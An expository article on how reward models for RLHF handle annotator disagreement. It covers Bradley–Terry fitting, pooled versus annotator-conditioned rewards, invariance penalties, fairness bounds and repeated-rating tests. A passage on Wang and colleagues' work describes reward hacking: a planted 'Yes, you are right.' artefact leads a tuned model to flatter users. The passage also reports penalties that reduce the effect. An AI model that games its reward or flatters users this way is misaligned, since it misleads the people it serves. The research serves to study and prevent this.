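# Annotator invariance and preference disagreement in reward models

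## What does a reward model learn from people who disagree?

A reward model, in practice a neural network, gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers fit it to people's judgements of earlier responses, then use its scores to adjust the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who supply the judgements, called annotators or raters, often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined the individual judgements behind two public datasets and found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of cases in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude cases where no annotator had more than a slight preference.

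The usual training method does not take into account that different people gave these answers, and researchers disagree about whether it should. Some want scores that do not depend on who judged, while others want scores that can vary from person to person.

### From choices to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline. A developer first trains a language model to imitate good answers that people have written, then collects comparisons, since it is often much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Each preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a record of which response an annotator chose. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is just the name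 Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred the other, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and warns that the information may be out of date. The pair does not include the annotator's reason, which may have been accuracy, the warning, or just a desire for a full sentence.

To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

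P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, or sigmoid. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. One can derive the formula by supposing that an annotator perceives each response's reward plus some random noise (from a Gumbel distribution) and picks whichever total is larger. Training then chooses the network's weights θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, i.e. to minimise

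L(θ) = − Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, and the sum runs over all preference pairs. Each pair pushes the two scores apart with a force proportional to 1 − σ(gap), the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite choice. Choices that the model already predicts well therefore hardly change it.

This loss depends only on the difference in reward between responses to the same prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged. A score of 3 on one prompt therefore can't be compared with a score of 3 on another.

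The developer then uses the fitted reward to tune the language model. Tuning maximises the average reward of the model's responses minus a penalty τ · KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the model being tuned, π₀ is the model before tuning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart their distributions over responses are. The exact solution multiplies the old probability of each response by e^(r/τ), where r is the response's reward, and rescales. A reward gap between two responses therefore multiplies the odds between them by e^(gap/τ), so when τ is small, even a small gap can make the model almost certain to produce the higher-reward response rather than the other.

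### Where the annotator drops out

The loss above has subscripts only for the prompt and the responses. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a study of how raters use rating scales, notes that the standard pooled objective drops the annotator index. The result is a pooled reward model, a single function fitted to everyone's choices.

Suppose that 100 annotators judge the same pair and 60 choose y over y′. The pair contributes −60 log σ(Δ) − 40 log(1 − σ(Δ)) to the loss, where Δ is the reward gap, and this is smallest when σ(Δ) = 0.6, or Δ = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. Three different populations could produce this split. In the first, all 100 would prefer y on a careful reading, but 80 click at random, so y gets 20 votes from the careful annotators and 40 from the others. In the second, 60 people would choose y every time and 40 would choose y′ every time. In the third, which is the Bradley–Terry model taken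 literally, all 100 share the same slight preference for y and the rest is noise. The loss depends only on the counts, not on who gave each label, so it is the same for all three populations at every setting of the weights, and so is every training step.

Asking the same people again would distinguish the populations, because members of a camp would answer similar questions consistently and the random clickers would not. Seeing this difference requires comparing each person's answers across many pairs, and the missing annotator index would have linked those answers.

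The two cases also call for different rewards. If the annotators were inattentive, the true gap is large and the pooled estimate of 0.405 is too small, but if they form two camps, 0.405 matches no one's preference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin between two responses. The second optimisation can undo that shrinkage. With τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds of y over y′ by about 58, so a model that produced the two equally often before tuning would afterwards produce y about 98% of the time when choosing between them. That is a good outcome if the 40 dissenting labels were mistakes, and a poor one if they were 40 people's real preferences.

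In practice, disagreement may not even shrink the reward gap. Many developers take a majority vote before training, which turns a 60/40 split into 100/0, so no finite gap minimises the loss for that pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models both on majority labels and on every individual label. Either way, the models' predictions were about as decisive on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. The gap of 0.405 assumes that many people judge the same pair and that the network can fit that pair freely. A real network has to generalise from few labels per pair, and can fail to learn the disagreement at all.

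Pooling also weights people by how much they label. Each comparison counts once, so an annotator with a thousand comparisons has a hundred times the influence of one with ten. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of the data at one stage of Anthropic's data collection.

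### Ignore the annotator, or condition on the annotator?

One response is to keep the annotator's identity out of the score. The pooled model does this only in a weak sense. It has no input for identity, but the text it scores can still correlate with who the annotator is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine medical experts who ask about niche topics and also prefer answers full of jargon. A pooled model may then learn to favor jargon on those topics. Annotator invariance is therefore a stronger requirement that the scores, or the features used to compute them, not depend on the annotator or the annotator's group. This requirement can be made precise in several ways.

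The other response is to condition the reward on the annotator, writing it as r(x, y, a), where a is the annotator's identity, group or record of past choices. The loss is the same except that each comparison uses the reward function of the person who made it. This works well for the two camps above, since the model learns a large positive gap for 60 people and a large negative gap for 40. But it handles the inattentive crowd badly, because labels from someone who clicks at random imply a gap of zero, and the model will represent a careless annotator as a person with no preference.

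Whether a reward model should ignore annotators' identities depends on why they disagree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when it comes from something inherent in the task. The case for ignoring identity is strongest where the disagreement is noise, since averaging over many people then recovers their common preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the view that disagreement is noise among the assumptions of the standard pipeline, along with the assumptions that each person has a preference about the responses and that the task validly captures it. If people had no preference about the responses, neither averaging their labels nor conditioning on their identities will find one.

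Real disagreements are hard to classify neatly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs and concluded that over 75% of disagreements were influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt, and that most reflected individual preferences rather than errors. This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as error, but weaker evidence for a conflict of values. Two people who read a vague prompt differently may want the same thing once it is explained, and a preference for short answers is a stable taste but hardly a moral position. People also use rating scales differently. Raj notes that on a scale from 0 to 100, some raters compress the range, some stretch it, and some start from a higher baseline.

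Even a developer who regards disagreement as noise has no reason to discard annotators' identities. *Users as Annotators* (2025) infers how attentive each user is from that user's past choices, which requires knowing which choices came from the same user. A developer can use identities to clean the data without making the reward model's score depend on them.

### Three things that go by the name of "group"

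In discussions of fairness and personalisation in reward models, "group" has at least three meanings, and a method that deals with one kind of group may do nothing about the others.

A trait such as gender can appear in the text being scored. Bai and colleagues checked their reward models for gender bias by scoring short sentences about 76 occupations while swapping gendered words, such as "lady" for "gentleman". The question is whether the score should change when the person in the sentence changes. It concerns only the prompt x and the response y, and would be the same if a single annotator had labelled everything.

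Which reply is better can depend on a trait of the user whom the language model serves. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, imagine two user bases sending the message "I'm struggling with a loss." One prefers a reply that affirms their faith, and the other prefers a secular reply. The message doesn't indicate which group the user belongs to, so the model needs other information about the user to serve both groups well.

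The trait can also belong to the annotator. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked people how harmful various prompts were. Those with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower ones. Annotator invariance and conditioning on the annotator both concern the annotator's traits. A reward model's scores could be unaffected by the gender of everyone mentioned in a text and still reproduce a difference between male and female annotators.

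Users and annotators get confused partly because they are sometimes the same person. In PRISM, people rated replies to prompts they had written themselves, so a reward conditioned on the annotator is also a reward for that user. In *PluriHarms*, raters judge prompts that somebody else might send, so using their scores to serve a user also requires deciding whose judgement should apply to whom.

Annotators can be grouped by their pattern of choices or by the instructions they work under, as well as by demographics.

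### Four datasets

Much of the evidence comes from a few public datasets, and only some of them show which judgements came from the same person.

| Dataset | What people judged | Annotators | Identity recorded? | Several people per item? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Responses, rated 1–100 | 1,500 | Yes, with a detailed profile | No |
| Community Alignment | Choice among four responses | 3,603 | Yes | At least 10 people on 2,582 prompts |
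| PluriHarms | Prompts, rated 0–100 for harm | 100 | Yes, with demographic and psychological traits | All 100 on every prompt |
| HH-RLHF | Choice between two responses | 115 | No | No |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced PRISM in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, filled in a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many about controversial topics or matters important to the participant, and rated the replies on a slider. Researchers turn these ratings into preference pairs by taking the higher-rated reply as the winner. Every rating links to a pseudonymous ID, but *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that no two PRISM annotators ever rated the same item. The data therefore cannot contain a 60/40 split on a single pair, and researchers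 can see disagreement only by comparing people across different conversations.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues built Community Alignment partly to fill that gap. It holds 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which gives a model more data for estimating one person's preferences. The researchers also prompted the language model to write candidate responses that represent diverse values, because ordinary sampling tends to produce four very similar answers. The same paper reports a separate survey of 15,000 people in the five countries, whose respondents are not the dataset's annotators.

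PluriHarms is smaller and more tightly controlled. Li and colleagues had 100 people in the United States rate the same 150 prompts, so the raters are easy to compare. Most of the prompts are borderline cases. The dataset contains no responses or preference pairs, however, so results on it apply to reward models only by analogy.

Bai and colleagues collected the HH-RLHF dataset in two parts. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful reply. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and gave equal weight to all the comparisons they kept. The workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time on average. Reward models trained mainly for one of the two qualities did much worse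 than chance on the other, so what annotators are trying to do can matter as much as who they are. The public data show which part a comparison belongs to but not who made it, so one can condition on the annotators' aim but not on their identity.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many open preference datasets do not release annotator identities. HelpSteer2 is one of them, so the paper's experiments on it use each label's index in place of the annotator's identity.

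## What does it mean to make a reward model invariant to its annotators?

Annotator invariance can mean three different things. One is so weak that every pooled reward model already has it, and another is so strict that it can remove a contested preference from the score altogether. Write G for the annotator's group, L for the label (which response the annotator chose) and f(x, y) for the reward, or for the internal features from which the network computes it. The three requirements are:

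- Blindness: the reward is a function r(x, y) with no input for the annotator or the group.
- Group independence: f(x, y) ⫫ G, where ⫫ means "is statistically independent of". The score of a judged response carries no information about which group judged it.
- Equal prediction: P(L | f, G) = P(L | f). For anyone who knows the features of both responses, learning the annotator's group does not help to predict the choice.

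### Blindness

Liu and colleagues point out that the standard preference model implicitly assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. Whether a reward model is blind to its annotators depends on its inputs, not on whether that assumption is true. A reward model trained on the labels of one person with unusual preferences would be just as blind as one trained on the labels of thousands of people.

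If a reward model is blind to its annotators, the same response to the same prompt gets the same score whoever reads it. The score can still correlate with the annotator's group through the text, as with the medical experts and their jargon.

### Group independence

Group independence requires the scores of all the responses one group judged to have the same distribution as the scores of all the responses the other group judged.

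When both groups of annotators judged the same items, any reward model that scores only the text satisfies group independence, because its scores have the same distribution in both groups. All 100 PluriHarms raters judged the same 150 prompts, so a model that scored those prompts by length would satisfy the requirement, and so would a model that copied the strictest rater. Group independence constrains a model only when the groups judged different items, as in PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts.

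A reward model can sometimes satisfy an invariance requirement without changing which responses it prefers. Only reward differences within a prompt matter, so the network can bring two groups' average scores closer together by subtracting a constant from all scores on prompts typical of one group. A developer can prevent this by applying the requirement to the difference between the two responses' scores rather than to the raw scores.

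Matching distributions can also be the wrong goal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives an example in which a variable X₁ causes the outcome Y in the same way in every dataset but varies more in some datasets than in others. A method that requires features to have the same distribution in every dataset would reject X₁, the one variable worth keeping. Something similar could happen with annotators. Suppose that experts ask harder questions, so the responses they compare differ more in accuracy. Everyone wants accurate answers, but requiring group independence would push the model to give accuracy less weight because its spread differs between the groups.

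A variant of the requirement, f ⫫ G | L, is that the features f be independent of the annotator group G among chosen responses and, separately, among rejected ones. This can constrain the reward model even when the groups judge identical items. If one group likes blunt answers and the other dislikes them, the first group's chosen responses will be mostly blunt and the second group's mostly not. A feature that encodes bluntness will then be distributed differently across the two groups' chosen responses, which violates the requirement.

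### Invariance to people mentioned in the text

Most published work on "invariant" reward models concerns attributes of the text, not annotators. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) is its main source. The paper starts from a common test of language classifiers, which changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and checks whether the output changes. Let Z be the detail that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z, with all else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

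Nobody observes both versions of a real text, so one can't check this condition directly on ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues derive testable consequences that depend on how the data arose. When the text causes the label Y, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and some common cause links Z to Y, an invariant predictor f must satisfy f ⫫ Z. When the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes a review to explain a star rating, f must satisfy f ⫫ Z | Y. Fairness researchers call these conditions demographic parity and equalized odds, respectively.

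Choosing the wrong condition can reduce a model's accuracy and make it more sensitive to changes it should ignore. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews to carry information about a random Z, then trained models to predict the star rating. Penalising dependence on Z within each rating reduced the share of predictions that flipped when Z changed to 1.4%. Penalising overall dependence reduced it only to 2.8% at best and lowered accuracy. On real reviews where the label caused the text, the overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives. Even satisfying the right condition doesn't prove that a model is invariant, because the condition constrains distributions, while invariance is defined for individual texts.

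For annotators, this definition mostly reduces to blindness. When annotators only judge text that others produced, changing an annotator's group doesn't change the text, so X(g) = X(g′) and every function of the text is counterfactually invariant to the group. The definition constrains a reward model only where annotators also shape the text, for instance by writing the prompts.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, brought counterfactual invariance to reward models. They sort responses into bins according to the unwanted attribute and add a penalty to the usual loss:

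loss = L(θ) + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

Here P_m is the distribution of the model's outputs in bin m, the sum runs over pairs of bins, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between two distributions. This "unconditional" penalty pushes the model towards f ⫫ Z, and a "conditional" version applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses.

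The first test used a deliberately planted artefact. In 80% of the training pairs the chosen response began with "Yes, you are right.", and in the other 20% the rejected response did. After a language model was tuned with an ordinary reward model, all 50 of its sampled answers contained the phrase on 92.67% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%.

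Of Wang and colleagues' results, the discrimination test is the easiest to mistake for annotator invariance. They took 35,567 HH-RLHF samples that contained demographic words and sorted them into 60 bins, one for each combination of four age, three gender and five racial categories. They then tuned language models with the resulting reward models and asked the language models for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. The score measures how much a person's age, gender and race affect the decisions, so lower is better.

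| Reward model used for tuning | Demographics stated | Race and gender implied by a name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 0.224 | 0.121 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.158 | 0.084 |
| Unconditional penalty | 0.009 | 0.107 | 0.058 |

The averages hide differences between age, race and gender. In the questions with names, the effect of age fell most, from 0.261 to 0.060 with the conditional penalty and 0.036 with the unconditional one. The effect of race fell only modestly, and the effect of gender was larger with the conditional penalty (0.264) than with the ordinary reward model (0.181).

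The 60 groups in this experiment are groups of people mentioned in the conversations, identified by keywords such as "elderly", "woman" and "hispanic", so the penalty did not compare annotators. It could reduce a prejudice against older patients that every annotator shared, but it would not affect a disagreement between annotators about bluntness.

A later method also focuses on text. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that Wang and colleagues' penalty works only if the developer names the unwanted attribute in advance. They split the network's internal representation into two parts, compute the reward from one, and train the other to carry no information about people's preferences. They examine biases towards length and flattery.

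### Equal prediction

Equal prediction comes from Arjovsky and colleagues' work on classifiers that fail in new surroundings. They imagine training a classifier to tell cows from camels with photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It learns the background and then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, one where 80% of the cows are in green pastures and another where 90% are. The link between grass and cows varies between these two "environments", but the link between an animal's shape and its species does not, which is evidence that the classifier should rely on shape.

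The principle is to find features such that one and the same classifier, working from those features, is the best possible in every environment. For the usual loss functions this is equivalent to saying that the expected label, given the features, is the same everywhere. If annotator groups take the place of environments, this is the equal-prediction requirement. In practice Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

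Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

where Φ is the network's output and R_e is its average loss in environment e. The gradient measures how much that environment's loss would improve if one rescaled the output. It is zero when the output already has the right scale for that environment, so the penalty pushes towards an output that no environment would need to adjust. A common substitute, which *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, is to penalise the spread of the losses across environments.

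Their second experiment shows the benefit of invariance when the unstable link really is an artefact. They used images of handwritten digits in which the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. They also coloured the images so that colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% at test. A rule that uses only colour would score 85% on average in training, if the environments are equally large, and 10% at test. A rule that uses only shape would score 75% throughout. A model trained on the pooled data would therefore favour colour, but comparing the two training environments shows that colour's link to the label is unstable.

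That comparison requires knowing which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the popular handwriting benchmark shuffles together data that originally came from different writers, which discards information about which patterns hold across writers. Pooling preference data discards the same kind of information about annotators, so a developer who wants equal prediction needs annotator identities or groups during training.

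The main difficulty in moving from photographs to preferences is that Arjovsky and colleagues' theory assumes the average label, given its true causes, is the same in every environment. The inputs can vary freely, and the amount of noise in the label can vary within limits. The assumption is plausible for cow photographs from two countries, but false by definition for two groups of people with different values, because the groups differ in how a response relates to the choice it produces. One can still impose equal prediction on such groups, but the theory then gives no reason to think that the features this removes are spurious.

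Noise is also a bigger problem for choices than for measurements, because random clicking pulls the probability of a choice towards 50%, whereas adding noise to a measurement leaves its average unchanged. Suppose that careful annotators choose the more accurate response 73% of the time and distracted ones 62% of the time. Both groups want the same thing, but accuracy predicts their choices to different degrees, so strictly requiring equal prediction would discard accuracy. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* uses different wordings of the same request as environments, and a related problem arises there because rewards are more reliable in some contexts than in others.

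Arjovsky and colleagues note that the empty set of features also satisfies equal prediction, because a model that uses no information about the responses makes a single prediction, which can be equally good for every annotator. The requirement is therefore useful only if some predictive features also satisfy it.

### Annotators as environments

An early attempt to treat each annotator as an environment came from research on emotion. In *The Invariant Ground Truth of Affect* (Makantasis, Pinitas and colleagues, 2022), 50 people played three short shooting games, then watched their own recordings and marked how intense each moment felt. The researchers cut the recordings into three-second windows and paired them, with a label for which was more intense. This produced about 50,000 pairs for each game, much like the preference pairs used to train reward models.

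A neural network described each window with 768 numerical features. For every player, Makantasis and colleagues recorded whether each feature correlated positively or negatively with intensity. They flagged players as outliers if their pattern of signs was unlike most people's. There were 16 outliers among the 50 players in two of the games and 8 in the third. They then kept only the features whose sign agreed for at least a fraction λ of the remaining players. This rule is looser than equal prediction because it allows differences in strength and a minority with the opposite sign. It worked best at λ = 0.7, which kept between 120 and 178 features and allowed the remaining players' choices to be predicted with 67% to 82% accuracy, depending on the game.

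When Makantasis and colleagues trained and tested models on the flagged players, accuracy was only 53% to 55%, close to guessing. Equally small random sets of unflagged players gave 62% to 76%, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. The researchers conclude that the flagged players were inconsistent, but each test predicted one player's labels from other players' labels, so the low accuracy shows only that the flagged players didn't resemble one another. Sixteen people whose ways of experiencing a game differed but were stable over time could produce the same result. The players also judged footage of their own games, so an unusual pattern may reflect how someone played rather than how they labelled. Makantasis and colleagues say that removing people makes the data less representative, and suggest building separate models for clusters of similar players instead.

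In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) make the case for this approach more explicitly. They infer a reward function from expert demonstrations of a task, treat each expert or group of experts as an environment, and apply Arjovsky and colleagues' gradient penalty. Experts may have personal preferences, but they assume that all experts are at least partly pursuing the same underlying goal, which the reward function should recover.

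In a small grid world, three groups of experts travel from the bottom left to the top right corner by different routes, and far more of the demonstrations follow one route than the others. An ordinary method overfits these demonstrations and partly fails to recover a meaningful reward. With the penalty, the recovered reward accounts for the different routes and is easier to reuse if, say, an obstacle appears. Invariance suits this task because all the experts want to reach the same corner. The penalty also helped in experiments with simulated robots when the researchers changed the robots' physical properties. But those demonstrations differed because of random noise added to the robots' actions, so the result is evidence about removing noise, not about reconciling experts who want different things.

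### A worked example: bluntness

Suppose annotators all compare the same pairs of responses, and the responses in each pair differ only in how blunt they are. For 80% of annotators, the blunter response has a reward 1 higher than the other response, and for the remaining 20% it has a reward 1 lower. Under the Bradley–Terry model, members of the majority choose the blunter response 73.1% of the time, and members of the minority choose it 26.9% of the time.

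A model that conditions on the group learns these two figures. A pooled model has only the overall rate to fit, 0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 26.9% = 63.9%, so it learns a single reward gap of log(0.639/0.361) ≈ 0.57. Under equal prediction, the model can't use bluntness, because bluntness predicts the two groups' choices in opposite ways. The responses differ in nothing else, so the model must predict 50% for everyone. One can also treat the minority as outliers and drop their labels, as Makantasis and colleagues do.

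The table gives the average log loss of each approach, where lower is better and guessing scores 0.693.

| Approach | Predicted chance of choosing the blunter response | Loss, majority | Loss, minority | Loss, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the group | 73.1% or 26.9% | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Pool | 63.9% | 0.602 | 0.865 | 0.654 |
| Drop the minority | 73.1% | 0.582 | 1.044 | 0.675 |
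| Equal prediction | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Pooling favors the majority. Its predictions are only slightly worse for the majority than the best possible, but for the minority they are considerably worse than guessing. Equal prediction treats the groups alike, but the resulting model reflects neither group's preferences. The minority are better off with it than with pooling only because the model no longer predicts the opposite of what they want. Dropping the minority gives the best possible loss on the remaining annotators but a worse loss than pooling on the full population, so a researcher who tests only on the remaining annotators would see an improvement.

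Blindness and group independence do not constrain the pooled model's weight on bluntness in this example. The model meets both conditions whether the weight is 0.57, 5 or −5, because it has no annotator input and both groups judged the same pairs.

A finite penalty gives a result between pooling and strict equal prediction. Adding the two groups' gradient penalties to the pooled loss reduces the fitted gap from 0.57 to about 0.28 at λ = 1 and about 0.06 at λ = 10. Penalising the difference between the groups' losses also pushes the gap towards zero, since that difference is 0.46 times the size of the gap and vanishes only when the gap is zero.

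When a developer tunes a language model with a gap of zero, the odds of the blunter response stay as they were before tuning. The model's bluntness then depends on the text it learned from earlier, and neither camp of annotators influences it, so a gap of zero is also not a compromise between them. By contrast, with the earlier tuning penalty of τ = 0.1, the pooled gap multiplies the odds of the blunter response by about 300, so nearly everyone gets blunt answers.

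### A general bound, and why it can be empty

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a general limit on how well a predictor can serve two groups if its predictions are independent of the group. Let the base rate be the share of a group's labels that are positive. Then

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |base rate in group 0 − base rate in group 1|

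A predictor's error in a group is at least the difference between the share of positive labels and the share of positive predictions, because every excess or missing positive is a mistake. Independence means that the share of positive predictions is the same in both groups. If the shares of positive labels differ, their distances from this common share add up to at least the gap between them. The two groups' errors therefore add up to at least that gap, so at least one group has an error of at least half the gap, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also points out.

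If the predictions are only approximately independent, the bound falls by the remaining difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions. Zhao and Gordon illustrated the trade-off on census data, where the task is to predict who earns at least $50,000 a year. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. They trained a network against an adversary that predicted gender from the network's features. At the strongest setting, the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners fell from 0.189 to 0.028, while the sum of the two groups' error rates rose from 0.275 to 0.360.

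For ordinary preference pairs, the same theorem usually doesn't show how much error comes from ignoring disagreement between annotators. The label records whether the annotator chose the first or the second response, and if the order is random, every group chooses the first response half the time, whatever its members want. Both base rates are then 50%, so the lower bound on the sum of the groups' errors is zero. Zhao and Gordon note that the bound imposes no constraint when the label is independent of the group.

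The actual increase in error can still be large. In the bluntness example, a model that must make the same choice for everybody will be wrong 26.9% of the time in one group and 73.1% in the other, so its error rates add up to 100% whichever choice it makes. A model given the group could reduce the sum to 53.8%, which is due to the randomness in people's own choices. The bound misses this difference because it depends only on how often each group gives each label, not on how the labels relate to the responses.

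Recoding the label makes the excess error from ignoring the group visible again. If the label records whether the annotator chose the blunter response, the base rates are 73.1% and 26.9%, and the bound is 46.2%, which exactly equals that excess error. This works because the developer already knows that people disagree about bluntness. The bound also applies without recoding to ratings of single items, such as whether a prompt is harmful, where some groups answer "harmful" more often than others.

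Zhao and Gordon also show that matching the distributions of features across the two groups brings the groups' error rates close together if their best decision rules are nearly the same and the labels contain little noise. Invariance is therefore much easier to defend when the groups' underlying judgments agree.

### When the group difference is an artefact

The bluntness example can be changed so that equal prediction gives the best result. Suppose each pair of responses differs in accuracy and, independently, in length. Every annotator gives accuracy a weight of 1, and nobody cares about length. The annotators work at two sites, where faulty labelling pages preselect one of the responses. The page preselects the longer response at the first site, which supplies 80% of the labels, and the shorter one at the second. Assume this shifts people's choices as much as a weight on length of +1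 at the first site and −1 at the second.

The pooled model learns a weight of 0.86 on accuracy and 0.55 on length, so it rewards padding that nobody wants. A model that conditions on the site learns the weight on accuracy correctly but attributes a preference for long answers to people at one site and for short answers to people at the other. Equal prediction removes length because it predicts choices in opposite directions at the two sites. It keeps accuracy because people at both sites choose the more accurate response 69% of the time.

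One can test each model on new labels from the two faulty pages, or on the choices that the same people would make on a page with nothing selected in advance. The log losses are:

| Approach | New labels from the faulty pages | Choices on a neutral page |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the site | 0.529 | 0.679 |
| Pool | 0.588 | 0.616 |
| Equal prediction | 0.619 | 0.586 |

On the neutral page, equal prediction comes close to the best possible loss of 0.582, and conditioning does worst. On new labels from the faulty pages, the order is reversed, with conditioning first, pooling second and equal prediction last, as in the bluntness example. A developer who compared the methods by how well they predict more labels of the same kind would therefore choose conditioning in both cases, which would be right for bluntness but wrong for length. Veitch and colleagues similarly argue that analysts of text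 classifiers must judge for each particular use whether a dependence is "spurious". In the length example, a developer could settle the question by having some annotators judge the pairs again on a neutral page, where the apparent taste for long or short answers would disappear.

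## How can rater error be told apart from a difference in values?

In the length example, asking the same people again on a neutral page settled the question. With real annotations, nobody knows in advance which condition to change. Some researchers therefore read the contested pairs and look for plausible reasons why raters would disagree. Others ask the same people again, in the same words or in different ones, and see which answers stay the same.

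### Reading the contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues read contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found ten possible causes of disagreement, which they sorted into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to more than 100%.

| Class | Possible cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
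| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled text in a response | 14% | 24% |

The errors in the last row are faults in the responses, such as invented facts, that some annotators miss and others consider less serious. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) concludes from these results that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements.

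The table supports only the claim that most contested pairs contain something people could reasonably disagree about. It doesn't show how many annotators really held those differing preferences, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the text and did not ask the annotators. In one pair about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one response had 356 words and the other 53. The annotators could plausibly have disagreed over length, but the pair would look the same if one of them had clicked carelessly. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

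The scores of a pooled reward model don't help identify contested pairs. A model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 78.6% where annotators agreed, 79.8% where they disagreed, and 82.0% where they strongly preferred opposite responses. Zhang and colleagues also used a small reward gap to predict strong disagreement, which worked slightly worse than guessing.

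### Asking the same person twice

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate lasting disagreement from momentary noise, however many labels one collects. Repeated questions to the same annotator can. Give each annotator a number m, the probability of choosing y minus the probability of choosing y′, so that m is 1 for someone who always chooses y and −1 for someone who always chooses y′. Let V be the variance of m across annotators, which measures how much of the disagreement persists. Then

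P(two different people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = V / 2

The formula distinguishes the three populations that all produced a 60/40 split:

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes answer | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% always choose y, 80% click at random | 48% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 60% always choose y, 40% always choose y′ | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Everyone chooses y 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 |

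V is above zero in the first row, even though everyone there has the same values, because some people are consistently more careful than others. A developer therefore also needs to know who changes their answers. In the first population, some people never change their answers and the rest change theirs half the time, but nobody consistently chooses y′.

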